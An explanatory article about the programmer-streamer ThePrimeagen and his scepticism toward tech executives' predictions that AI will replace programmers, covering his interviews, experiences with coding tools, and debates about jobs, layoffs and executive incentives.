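# ThePrimeagen's responses to tech executives who predict that AI will replace programmers

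## Who is ThePrimeagen, and what did the executives predict?

Michael Paulson, who goes by ThePrimeagen online, is a software engineer and former Netflix employee who comments on programming for a large audience of programmers. Much of his recent commentary concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write prose and code on request, and technology executives' claims about them. Between early 2024 and early 2025, three of those executives made predictions that programmers argued about for months. They were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the dominant maker of high-end AI chips; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their predictions were more varied and mostly more hedged than the headlines, which tended to reduce all three to the message that AI was about to replace programmers.

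### Paulson's career and videos

Paulson spent ten years at Netflix. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for ThePrimeagen*, he calls himself a "tools engineer" because he mostly built software for other developers there. He also wrote code that keeps Netflix's television app connected to its servers. He liked having programmers as customers because they usually want what they ask for, which he thinks is less true of the general public. He remembers an earlier job at Schedulicity as close to factory work, because day after day he fetched records from the database and showed them on web pages.

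He later left Netflix to stream full-time. freeCodeCamp, a charity that teaches programming, interviewed him soon afterwards and reported that he coded live on the streaming site Twitch for about a dozen hours a week, with more than 1,000 people watching. His YouTube videos come from those streams. In his reaction videos, he talks through a news story or an executive's claim; two from mid-2026 run 13 minutes each. He also co-hosts The Standup, a weekly podcast about software that began in 2025, according to Play Podcasts. Nearly all of this is unscripted speech, so his opinions are hard to quote accurately, though easy to paraphrase.

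### Huang: children need not learn to code

At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Huang said that for ten or fifteen years, almost everyone on a stage like that one would have told the audience that their children must learn computer science. He believed "almost exactly the opposite", according to the subtitled recording on VoiceTube. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* quotes his main argument: "It is our job to create computing technology such that nobody has to program." He said people would instruct computers in ordinary human language, and in that sense "everybody in the world is now a programmer". They could spend the time saved on biology, education, manufacturing or farming, he said.

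The "opposite" of "it is vital that children learn to program" could mean that learning to program is not vital, or that children should not do it. The headlines took the second reading, but the rest of the speech fits the first better. Huang's point was that programming would stop being a barrier, and he closed the passage by saying that "it is vital that we upskill everyone", by which he meant teaching people when and how to use AI. He had expressed the same idea a year earlier, when he told an audience at Berkeley that "literally everyone can program a computer", as Thubron noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids*.

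The clip drew immediate objections. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead replied that people had predicted for more than 30 years that some tool would kill coding, yet there were still too few programmers. He expected AI to open coding to more people, as desktop publishing had done for design.

A month later, at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose, a journalist asked Huang whether he still held this view. Moore reports a milder answer in *Nvidia CEO says don't give up learning new skills*. Huang said people ought to learn all kinds of skills, and he listed coding with juggling, the piano and calculus. Programming was "not going to be essential for you to be a successful person", he said, but anyone who wanted to learn it should, "because we're hiring programmers". He said most people would need the ability to prompt an AI, which he compared to giving instructions to a teammate.

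The claim in this form is hard to dispute, because even long before LLMs, most successful people had never written a program. In Dubai, Huang went further and promised technology that would spare everyone the need to program, but he gave no date. He also never said that companies would employ fewer software engineers. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in May of that year, he warned against talking graduates out of the profession, in case "the United States needs more software engineers than ever". This warning is much harder to reconcile with the headlines of 2024 than with what he said at GTC.

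### Zuckerberg: an AI that works as a mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg made his prediction on an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast released on 10 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). "Probably in 2025", he said, Meta and the other companies working on the problem would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer that you have at your company" (Wccftech, *Mark Zuckerberg Predicts AI Might Replace Mid-Level Engineers In 2025*).

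"Mid-level engineer" usually means a programmer who completes ordinary features without close supervision but does not design large systems. The prediction is therefore about a coding agent, an LLM set up to carry out a software task by itself. It reads the files, changes them, runs the tests and submits the result, which is much more than suggesting the next line while a person types.

The word "replace" comes from Wccftech's headline. Zuckerberg himself spoke of an AI that could do this kind of work, and said it would be expensive to run at first. Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan confronted Mark Zuckerberg with AI going rogue* also quotes him as telling Rogan that AI would "probably create more creative jobs" than it eliminates. Rude Vulture is a minor outlet, so the quote is worth checking against the recording before anyone relies on it.

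Later in January, he repeated the forecast to investors on Meta's earnings call, saying that 2025 would be the year of an AI engineering agent with the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer" (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He again qualified the prediction, saying that the dramatic change in how companies build software might not come until the following year. He was therefore predicting only that such an agent would exist by the end of 2025.

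In the spring of 2025 Zuckerberg turned to forecasting the share of code that AI would write. WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him in April saying that "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" on a single project within a year. A separate interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast is titled *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. People often conflate these statements with the one he made to Rogan, which was about an engineer's level of ability rather than a proportion of the code.

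### Amodei: 90 percent of the code in three to six months

Amodei's prediction has the most precise deadline of the three. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, in the second week of March 2025. The Council's president, Michael Froman, had asked him about jobs, and whether AI would let everyone do more or leave everyone on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two and used programming as his example, since AI was making the most progress there.

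In the transcript that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". Counted from the date of the talk, the first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026. Most retellings lose the difference between the "I think" in the first prediction and the "may" in the second.

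Amodei then said that programmers would still have to specify the conditions the software must meet, decide what the application is for and how to design it, fit the new code to code that others had written, and use some common sense to judge whether a design was secure. He thought human productivity would rise for as long as AI was bad at those tasks. But he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", first in programming and then in every other industry. He gave no date for that step. The only figure he gave for his confidence that evening, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", was for a broader forecast that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer.

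Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Fore took him to mean all code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research charitably interpreted him as referring only to Anthropic's code. The prediction is much easier to meet under Redwood's interpretation, because a company that builds coding models will adopt them long before a bank or a hospital does.

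Within days, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with him. Krishna told an audience at the SXSW festival that AI might write 20 to 30 percent of code, and that there were as many cases where automated programming made no sense as simple ones where it did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying at the time that AI wrote more than 25 percent of his company's new code.

### Why these are three different claims

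Huang's prediction was about what people should learn, Zuckerberg's was about what level of engineer AI could match, and Amodei's was about how much of the code AI would write. Any one of these could come true without the others. Ordinary people might get all the small programs they want by asking in English while companies still need mid-level engineers for everything large, in which case Huang would be right and Zuckerberg wrong. An agent might match a mid-level engineer but cost so much to run that few companies use it, so AI's share of the code would stay low. And if agents wrote most of the code, people who can read code and find its faults might become more valuable, which would be a reason to learn programming.

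The share of code is the easiest of these measures to misread. The fraction of new code that AI writes is different from the fraction of an engineer's work that AI does, and both are different from the fraction of jobs lost. Suppose an engineer spends a fraction *s* of the week writing code, and AI takes over 90 percent of that writing without using any of the engineer's time. The same work then takes 1 − 0.9*s* of a week, so the engineer's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9*s*). That factor is about 1.4 if writing code fills 30 percent of the week, and about 1.8 if it fills half. Only an engineer who did nothing except write code would become ten times as productive. In practice the gain would be smaller, since somebody has to check what the AI wrote. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* similarly guesses that AI that writes 90 percent of the code probably makes engineers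 less than twice as productive.

How productivity affects jobs depends on demand. If each engineer produces 1.8 times as much, about 45 percent of engineers become surplus when demand for software stays the same, and none do when demand grows by the same factor. Krishna expected demand to grow, arguing that the most productive company gains market share and can then offer more products. This argument is incomplete for the whole industry, because one company's gain in share is another's loss, and total employment holds up only if the market itself grows. Still, it shows why a forecast about code cannot be used as a forecast about employment. The article in which Fore reported Amodei's 90 percent also included the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection that software development jobs would grow by 17 percent between 2023 and 2033, and the two forecasts are logically compatible.

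Amodei later moved from the first measure to the second. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, ITPro reported, he said that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end". This is a much bolder claim, since it covers all of the work, including the design and security decisions he had reserved for people in March 2025.

### Paulson's replies

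Searches found no dated, quotable reply from Paulson to any of these three predictions, though he may well have given one on an untranscribed stream. They did find videos about later claims and events at the same companies.

The closest Paulson came to answering Amodei was in a video from 29 May 2026. Three days earlier, Rogelberg (2026) had reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions* that Amodei and Altman, the head of OpenAI, were retreating from their warnings about white-collar employment. Paulson discussed that retreat in the video. *CEOs walk back the AI jobs apocalypse* (YouTube Summaries, 2026) is a machine-generated summary that helps locate the video but isn't a reliable source for his words. The summary is about unemployment and doesn't mention the 90 percent figure.

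On 12 June 2026 he criticized another claim from Anthropic, that coding is "solved", in a video summarized in YouTube Summaries' *"Coding Is Solved" Is a Lie* (2026). He was responding to Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A third video, "What is Zuckerberg doing?", reacts to a *Wired* story about morale in one of Meta's AI units, according to YouTube Summaries' *Inside Meta's "soul-crushing" Applied AI org*. It is not a response to the Rogan interview, as its title might suggest.

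The source for ThePrimeagen's view on employment in general is somewhat firmer. In its undated notes to the interview, freeCodeCamp reports that he thinks AI will create more developer jobs than it destroys. None of the three executives had explicitly said the opposite, although Amodei came close in his remark about islands.

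## Why does he doubt that AI will soon replace programmers?

Paulson gave his reasons most fully in a March 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which lasted more than five hours and spent about forty minutes on programming with AI. Fridman, a programmer and AI researcher who uses AI tools heavily, argued back at several points. Neither man mentioned Huang, Zuckerberg or Amodei in that part, so Paulson was giving his view of the technology, not answering the executives.

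Paulson's doubts concern the near future. When Fridman asked whether AI would eventually replace programmers, Paulson complained that "eventually" could mean five years or a hundred, and then granted the point. He said that if progress continued at its current rate, programming as a hard skill (his term for technical ability learned by practice) would become unnecessary "way, way down the road", but he refused to guess when. Much of his evidence for his doubts came from the tools he had tried by early 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so some of that evidence is out of date. His other arguments are about people and about software in general, and better agents don't automatically refute them.

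### Predictable work

Paulson's general rule was that AI is pleasant to use for predictable work and unpleasant for anything else. He found it great at TypeScript, a language widely used in web development, and poor at Zig, a newer language with less documentation. This is to be expected, since AI learns from existing text, which includes far more TypeScript than Zig. The rule also explains why he thought people misjudge which tasks are hard for AI. Quicksort, a classic method of sorting a list, looks difficult to a beginner, but he called it probably the simplest thing you could ask an AI to write, because so many people have already explained it.

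By the same rule, Paulson conceded that AI may be able to do some developers' work. When Fridman said that many developers had written to him worried about their profession, Paulson advised them to try to make themselves irrelevant with AI. Anyone who succeeded, he said, had been doing work "just slightly too complicated to automate", such as building simple applications that fetch records from a database and display them in tables. He compared this to building Lego from a finished design and said it was "not really programming". He has described his old job at Schedulicity in similar terms.

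That last remark makes his position too easy to defend. If work stops counting as programming once a machine can do it, AI will never replace programmers, even if the people who were paid to do that work lose their jobs. He didn't estimate how much of the work companies now pay programmers for is predictable in his sense, which would be more useful to know.

### Copilot and the trouble with reviewing

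GitHub Copilot suggests the next lines of code while a programmer types. Paulson got early access to it and remembers being astonished when it correctly predicted an "if" statement. But over time he noticed that he "kept introducing bugs". He concluded that he thought less critically when reading code than when writing it, so he was accepting suggestions he would never have written himself. He also found that he planned worse when the code came faster. He often writes a small function with an eye to what the program will need 2,000 lines later, which he compared to thinking ahead in chess.

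He had told a version of this story before in *AI is Overrated*, a freeCodeCamp interview released on 17 May 2024 with a subtitle about why he removed Copilot from his editor. On Fridman's podcast ten months later, he said he had stopped using it about six months earlier. Either he went back to it in between or one of the dates is imprecise. The freeCodeCamp host, the site's founder Quincy Larson, agreed with him that AI was useful but overhyped, and that developers needed to slow down and improve their foundations. In his notes to the episode, Larson left open whether the models would keep improving or reach a plateau.

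Paulson partly blamed himself for his trouble with Copilot. He called it a "skill issue", programmers' slang for blaming a tool for one's own lack of ability, and said he meant it literally. Fridman replied that correcting AI-written code is a skill, which he was deliberately practising, and that it includes working out what information the AI hasn't been given. He kept a large, messy collection of prompts for this. He thought developers who didn't practise were falling behind.

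Fridman had also said that in the long term, better models and tools would make much of this careful prompting unnecessary. Paulson asked whether, in that case, anyone had fallen behind by waiting. He suggested that Fridman might be learning to use punch cards just before better machines arrived. Fridman replied that a feel for what information a model has and lacks would carry over to later models.

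At least one later case supports Paulson on this point. In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (2026), a programmer describes leaving his employer of nearly two decades that February, partly because it was "years behind" in adopting AI. By March he wrote that "in my professional capacity I no longer write code myself". His years at a company that lagged behind had delayed him very little. But he was already a very experienced programmer, so his case shows only that an expert can catch up quickly.

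### Devin and debugging

Paulson had also tried Devin, an early coding agent. He liked the idea of handing it the small bugs that sit in every company's backlog and coming back to finished fixes. But he found that it succeeded more often the narrower he made the task, down to adding a single icon that printed a message when clicked. It produced strange results when he specified too little and failed altogether when he specified too much. He ended up rewriting its output each time and wishing he had just got better at Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages. "I feel like I'm not saving anything yet", he said.

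He also missed having "an intern that cares", who would come back a day later having thought of a better design. Fridman thought part of this would be easy to automate, since a program can repeatedly check whether the result could be improved, but that knowing when to stop would be hard.

They agreed that AI was bad at debugging. As Paulson understood it, a model read the bug report, guessed which part of the code was most likely to have caused the bug, and changed that part. He gave the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainer was receiving large numbers of LLM-written reports of security flaws. Such a report might flag a risky text-copying function even though the line before it already prevented the problem.

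These complaints are now the most outdated part of the interview. An agent can run the program and its tests to check whether a fix worked, so it no longer depends on one guess about where the fix belongs. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, dates the change to a "November inflection point" in 2025. Other sceptics changed their minds in the following months. In January 2026, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, compared AI's coding ability to "a flickering light bulb" and said that humans had written 95 percent of his company's new product, according to Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most Junior Programmers*. He now gives his work to agents first, and explains why in an interview listed as Metacast's *DHH's new way of writing code*.

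Paulson's complaint about Copilot has held up better because it was about his own attention rather than the quality of the suggestions. A person who reads code less critically than he writes it has a bigger problem when an agent produces thousands of lines a day. A heading in Willison's post reads "The bottleneck has moved to testing". In a January 2026 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, started by bigwheels (2026), a commenter quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used agents heavily but still advised, "if you have any code you actually care about I would watch them". Better models make fewer mistakes, which reduces the damage from careless review, but they also give the reviewer less reason to stay alert.

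Theo Browne, a programmer with his own YouTube channel, answered Paulson's more recent criticisms of agents in a video on 5 May 2026. According to YouTube Summaries' *Prime is right about AI* (2026), another machine-generated summary, Browne conceded most of the specifics. He agreed that reviewers face a growing number of poor changes from people who never read what their AI wrote, and that letting agents' output into a product without human approval is harmful. He disagreed that agents were a net loss for serious engineering. He said experienced engineers could get more done with tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and he blamed the problems on how teams used them.

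Browne is probably right that this is a process problem, but fixing the process takes time. If a team requires a person to approve every change, the review time reduces the productivity gain. How much of the gain remains depends on how far the team can trust the agent and its tests, and that changes as the tools improve.

### Is English too ambiguous to program in?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025, Fridman suggested that English could be the next programming language. Programmers had already moved from assembly, which spells out the processor's individual instructions, to C and later to Python, and each move was painful for people used to the older language. Paulson replied that English was nowhere near usable for this because it is ambiguous. He expected people to invent a stricter language for prompts, at which point they would be "just programming" again in another high-level language.

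Clients have always given human programmers ambiguous instructions in English. "Let customers delete their accounts", for example, leaves unclear whether their old invoices should go too, and what happens to an order that is still in the post. A competent programmer fills some of the gaps from experience and asks about the others, and nobody has had to invent a stricter English for clients. Earlier in the conversation, Fridman had suggested that AI tools might also ask follow-up questions about whatever the user had left unclear.

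By 2026, professionals were delivering software without writing the code themselves, as *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* describes. Ambiguity did not keep natural language out of programming, so Paulson's claim was too pessimistic as a forecast about tools. His claim holds up better as a reminder that a person or a tool must still decide whatever the English leaves open. If an agent decides without telling the user, the user may not learn there was a choice until a customer asks about missing invoices. Recognizing such gaps is part of a programmer's skill. They also lend some support so far to Paulson's prediction of a stricter language, since a careful written specification serves much of the same purpose.

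He also said that describing a change to a large program could take "pages and pages", and that at some length it becomes faster to write the code. But an agent that has read all the program's files needs a much shorter description than one that hasn't, just as a colleague who knows the program needs less explanation than a newcomer.

### Would easier programming mean more jobs?

Paulson thought that programmers would still be fine even if he was wrong about English and anyone could program in it. More people could then make software, so there would be more of it, and all of it would need maintenance, which he called "a real big snowballing effect". He also said that every improvement in computing so far had led to more jobs.

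Fridman objected that if people can program in ordinary language, the pool of people who can get programming jobs changes rapidly. He said this worried the developers who wrote to him. More programming jobs in total would not necessarily protect current programmers' pay or position. Paulson answered with the argument about long descriptions, which doesn't really address this concern.

Paulson's argument also assumes that people will do the extra maintenance that more software requires. That was a safe assumption in early 2025. But an agent that could work through a backlog of small bugs, as Paulson wanted Devin to do, would take over some of the work that he expected to create jobs.

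The historical record supports him less than it appears to. Past improvements raised the number of programmers because demand for software grew faster than each programmer's output. Compilers, which translate high-level languages into machine instructions, made software far cheaper to write, and businesses wanted far more of it. Demand has therefore been very elastic so far, which is a fair reason to doubt confident forecasts of mass unemployment among programmers. But a compiler needs a person to write exact instructions for it, and an agent is the first tool that can write those instructions too. Paulson's own concession also counts against the argument, because if programming will one day be unnecessary, the pattern must break at some point, and we can't predict when from past growth.

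In its notes to a 2025 podcast episode, freeCodeCamp described an article by a developer with more than 25 years of experience. He reasoned that if AI made programmers much faster, there should be a wave of cheap, hastily made software, but he found that the numbers of new GitHub repositories, phone apps and domain names were all flat. He meant this as evidence against the marketing of AI tools, but it counted equally against Paulson's expectation that the amount of software would snowball. The figures predate the better agents of late 2025, so they are weak evidence about what has happened since.

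Paulson also said that many companies didn't let their staff use AI, and he wondered whether there was enough computing power for everyone to use it at once. These practical obstacles are only reasons for replacement to come later.

### Why he tells beginners to learn hard skills

He sounded most annoyed in the interview when he discussed advice to young people. He had seen someone reply to a post by the entrepreneur Pieter Levels that nobody in 2025 should be acquiring hard skills, because AI would supply them. Paulson called such advice "really damning" for young people. He said that AI gets code wrong in a huge number of cases, and that as a program grows, the model starts "sloshing back and forth between bugs", where each fix brings back an earlier fault. A person with hard skills can step in at that point, but anyone else has to wait for a better model, so "your skill ceiling is bound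 to whatever they are."

He admitted that this was a bet, and said that skipping the skills may be a good one if you believe LLMs will be vastly better than humans within a year. But someone who skips learning to program and turns out to need it is stuck, while someone who learns it unnecessarily has only lost some time, and has probably learned a good deal about solving problems. Even as the tools get better, this argument holds as long as there is real doubt about how far and how fast they will improve, though it weakens as that doubt shrinks.

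A beginner with an AI agent can build more now than in 2025, including things that would once have taken years of study. But anyone else with the same agent can build the same things, so it is hard to charge for that ability. Fridman gave another reason to learn, saying that people who know how a computer works are better at steering and correcting an AI. Paulson agreed, and said he wanted his own children to learn to program even if they had to abandon the skill in twenty years, because he expected there to be fields by then that nobody had yet imagined.

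He made the case again on 13 March 2026, in a video about the YouTuber PewDiePie, who had taught himself enough to train his own coding model. According to YouTube Summaries' *PewDiePie embraces failure, Linux, and coding* (2026), he argued that when developers hand every fault to an agent, they get worse at persisting with a hard problem, at working out what an error message means, and at learning in general. Browne agreed about junior developers who let the agent do everything. Neither seems to have offered evidence beyond experience, but the claim is plausible because few people get good at something they never do.

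Browne's second objection, according to YouTube Summaries, was that it was wrong to describe AI as replacing juniors, because the market was collapsing for routine code, not for engineers who understand systems. Paulson had said nearly the same thing about Lego. But juniors have traditionally been paid to write routine code while they learned to understand systems. If that work disappears, a beginner can follow Paulson's advice and still struggle to find an employer who will pay them while they learn.

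### Cheap code and expensive decisions

In a later talk, Paulson focused much less on AI's mistakes and much more on what experience is for. The source is *AI Amplifies Experience*, an undated summary written by a language model, apparently in 2026, so the wording below is not his. The summary neither names nor links to the video, and the main example still needs to be checked against the recording.

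The talk reportedly began with Paulson's crisis of confidence. He had been programming for 20 years, or some 6,000 days, and had once been able to write 15,000 lines of code in a week. Now Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, was claiming 37,000 lines a day with AI. Paulson wondered what his experience was still worth. He decided that when code takes almost no effort to produce, the value lies in knowing which code to write, because a bad decision affects everything built on top of it.

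His example was an AI that proposed forking Chromium to fix a trivial problem with a web page. Chromium is the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, and forking it means maintaining a separate copy. He said it takes six hours to compile even on recent hardware. Whoever forks it also has to merge every later security fix. An experienced programmer would see at once that this fix is far worse than the problem, while a beginner might watch the agent do it and be impressed.

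He reportedly described bad choices as a "2^n problem", meaning that the harm they do grows exponentially. The summary doesn't explain the formula, but a simple model shows how it could work. Suppose a project involves 20 independent design decisions and any wrong one causes serious trouble. A developer who gets each decision right 90 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of getting all 20 right. At 99 percent per decision, the chance is about 82 percent. A modest difference in judgement therefore makes a large difference in results, and those results arrive sooner when an agent builds quickly on every decision.

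The model depends on mistakes being hard to undo, but many are easier to undo now that code takes little time or money to produce. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, wrote that in 2025 code became "effectively free and instant" to produce and lines of code became disposable. A team can discard a badly designed component and have an agent write another by the afternoon, but it can't do the same with the format of ten years of customer data or an interface that other companies have built their products on. Majors still concluded that AI requires more engineering discipline, which is close to Paulson's view, but that discipline matters most for the decisions that remain hard to reverse.

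Not every experienced programmer feels the advantage that Paulson describes. In *Programming experience is no longer a moat* (July 2026), a programmer with a computer science degree and more than 15 years of practice in over eight languages says he felt he no longer had much of an edge over someone who had only learned React, a toolkit for web interfaces. One person replied that perhaps he had been good at producing code but had never learned architecture. Paulson makes the same distinction, and it is hard to test because anyone whose experience has lost its value can be told that it was the wrong kind.

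The Chromium story has the same weakness as the Devin story, since it is about one bad proposal by one tool, and a better agent might not make it. Willison offers contrary evidence. He had expected that building a web browser would take elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines of code, but one engineer working with a single agent produced a solid basic browser renderer in three days and 20,000 lines. Willison called the engineer talented, and somebody had to keep the project that small, so the case is equally consistent with Paulson's claim that experience multiplies what AI can do and Browne's claim about experienced engineers. But agents can now do much of what Paulson listed in 2025 as beyond them, and neither man has shown that they will remain unable to choose a sensible design.

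## Why does he say executives make these claims?

Part of Paulson's explanation for why so many executives spoke as if the technology were nearly ready is that they stood to gain. Under this incentive argument, a prediction deserves less trust if the person making it benefits from being believed. An executive who says that AI will do programmers' work might win publicity for AI products, attract investors or gain a respectable reason for layoffs. Paulson has touched on all three and said most about layoffs, but no traceable source shows him setting them out together. In his recorded remarks on publicity and investors, he complains of exaggeration and mostly leaves listeners to infer the motive. Most of the evidence again comes from machine-generated summaries of his videos.

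### The retreat of May 2026

On 26 May 2026, Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Rogelberg reported the same day that David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, was also casting doubt on mass job losses.

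Paulson discussed both men in his video of 29 May. According to YouTube Summaries, he argued that executives who had spent two years predicting the end of entry-level office work were now backing away from that prediction. He said the huge productivity gains they had promised had appeared only in the AI labs' own revenue. He cited complaints from companies that buy AI. Uber's chief operating officer had said that its AI spending was getting harder to justify, because a figure like "25 percent of code changes came from AI" didn't translate into more features for customers. Uber had used up a year's AI budget in four months. The chief executive of Linear, a software company, had said that the only people making money were "selling shovels".

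Paulson said he found the earlier warnings confusing and self-defeating, which fits poorly with the incentive argument. If Amodei hurt his own company by warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, a wish to sell more AI doesn't explain the warning very well.

### Publicity for AI products

Few sources record why Paulson thinks executives make these claims. In March 2025, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his "big gripe with AI has nothing to do with its capabilities". He was annoyed by "a whole group of people" who told young people to stop programming, but he didn't say what that group stood to gain. His co-host TJ came closer to suggesting a motive in an episode of *The Standup with ThePrimeagen* that Play Podcasts lists under 22 January 2026. The episode was about Worldcoin, Altman's project for proving that people are human by scanning their irises, and its pitch for a basic income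 funded by AI. An executive who offers a remedy for lost jobs has a reason to predict them, but the show notes don't record whether anyone on the podcast made that argument.

In May 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, advised people not to listen to chief executives, who he said have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026). That interest is a good reason to expect them to exaggerate what AI can do, but it is a weaker explanation for warnings about jobs, because people with the same interest disagree about those. After Davos in January, Kahn (2026) reported that other chief executives expected AI to affect jobs more slowly than Amodei did. Huang, who sells the chips that AI runs on, partly blamed overconfident chief executives for the popular belief that AI will wipe out much of the workforce, according to Fortune.

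Searches found no remark from 2025 in which Paulson accused Microsoft of using cheap tools to lock developers in. The nearest match is an episode of The Standup from 13 June 2025 called "Microsoft Admits Defeat in AI?". Microsoft had just released the code of Copilot Chat, an assistant for its VS Code editor, and the show notes include the question of whether this was a panic move as rivals such as Cursor took its users. That is almost the opposite of lock-in. The suspicion is still reasonable, because GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns, introduced usage limits based on tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in April 2026 (Willison, 2026), and developers who had come to rely on it could now run out. But agents process far more text than the old line-by-line suggestions did, so rising costs would explain the limits just as well as a plan to trap customers.

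### Money from investors

Paulson's remark that only the AI labs' revenue had grown is about who benefits from the excitement, and doesn't show that he thinks the labs' executives made their predictions to raise money. Stout (2026) made that argument in February, writing that the chief executives who warn about jobs have taken billions of dollars without the returns to justify them. A forecast of mass replacement would help reassure their investors, because an AI tool that helps programmers competes for a company's software budget, whereas one that replaces them could take a share of their salaries, usually a much larger sum. Stout himself runs an AI company, webAI, so he may gain if investors lose faith in the biggest labs.

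In May 2026, Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings about job losses while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. This counts against the simple version of the theory that executives predict job losses to attract investors, because if it were true, their warnings should have been strongest then.

A more flexible version of this explanation is still possible. Private investors in a young company may like to hear that it will replace whole professions. A company about to go public also has to worry about regulators, nervous customers and legal responsibility for what it tells shareholders, so it has reasons to sound calmer. But this version explains a warning and its withdrawal equally well, so neither is evidence for it. Altman's own explanation, that fewer jobs had disappeared than he expected, can at least be checked against labour statistics.

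The retreat was also incomplete. In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah repeated the company's warnings at a Vatican conference on AI ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading toward a stock market listing, so the approaching share sales alone can't explain what either company said.

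Amodei's softer message was still a strong sales pitch. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, everyone does the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and "kind of 10xs their productivity." *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the full passage. The gain is tenfold only if AI does 90 percent of the whole job, not just of the coding, and everyone stays employed only if demand grows to match. Investors could like this version more than the old one, since the predicted gains are the same and the public would be less angry.

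### Cover for layoffs

Paulson's clearest statement about motive comes from "Layoffs are getting Wild", an undated video from around May 2026 or later, with the finance YouTuber Big A. YouTube Summaries' *Four AI-era layoffs ranked by absurdity* reports that they argued companies now feel forced to blame AI for layoffs, because investors punish those that don't. Their example was Intuit, which makes TurboTax. The summary doesn't always separate the two speakers, so some of this may be Big A's view. They thought many of the layoffs were defensible, and objected more to the explanations and to how companies treated people.

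ClickUp, which makes project-management software, had cut 22 percent of its staff while calling its business stronger than ever and promising a "100x organization". Paulson worked out that a 100x organization would have to do a year's work in 3.65 days, which he thought impossible for any work that involves making decisions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had cut about 1,100 people and hired about 1,100 interns. The video raised the possibility that Cloudflare was replacing experienced staff with cheaper ones and betting that AI would make up the difference.

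They also discussed Meta, which laid off about 8,000 people, some 10 percent of its staff, on 20 May 2026. According to the video, Meta needed the money for AI equipment, and AI had not directly replaced those workers. Paulson discussed Meta again in "What is Zuckerberg doing?", which is about its Applied AI unit of roughly 6,500 people. Meta had drafted engineers into the unit to write roughly two coding puzzles a week for training and testing models, and those who refused had to leave. According to YouTube Summaries, Paulson mocked the workers' comparison of the unit to a gulag but agreed that meaningless work is demoralizing. He blamed poor management and low morale and expected a slow decline. He doesn't seem to have accused Zuckerberg of using AI as an excuse.

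Later reporting suggests that Meta's leaders did believe AI could replace employees. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes a Reuters investigation into a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior staff drew up in January 2026. The plan would shrink many teams by 60 percent through layoffs and transfers, and three to five people with AI would do the work of ten to twenty. Meta planned one round of cuts for May and another for November. Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round the night before the first, when employees were already in open revolt.

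This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was only a cover story. A company might tell the public that AI is replacing people when it isn't, but it has little reason to write the same thing in secret planning documents. The plan also suggests that Zuckerberg meant what he said in 2025 about an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer.

It doesn't show that he was right. Gergely reports that some teams lost 30 to 40 percent of their people and struggled with the remaining work. Meta had also moved 20 to 30 percent of its infrastructure and product engineers to AI training work, and some took essential knowledge of their old systems with them. A series of outages followed, including one that let people take over Instagram accounts by asking an AI bot to change the email address. Meta cut jobs because of what its leaders expected AI to do, and the results suggest they expected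 too much too soon. They may also have cut jobs to help pay for AI equipment.

The reason an employer gives for a layoff may differ from the real cause. A company can cite AI when the software already does the work, when managers hope it soon will, when the company needs money for chips, or when it hired too many people and wants a reason that sounds like progress. AI has replaced someone only if it does the work they used to do. To establish that, a researcher would need to know whether the company kept up its output without hiring again. Meta, for example, laid off a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, but had hired enough people by 2025 to return to its 2022 size.

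The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, thinks companies are using it as an excuse for layoffs. Fortune (2026) quoted him in March as saying that until December 2025, AI was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting. If he is right, companies were wrong when they said AI had taken over the work of people they laid off before then. His argument doesn't apply to later cuts, including Meta's.

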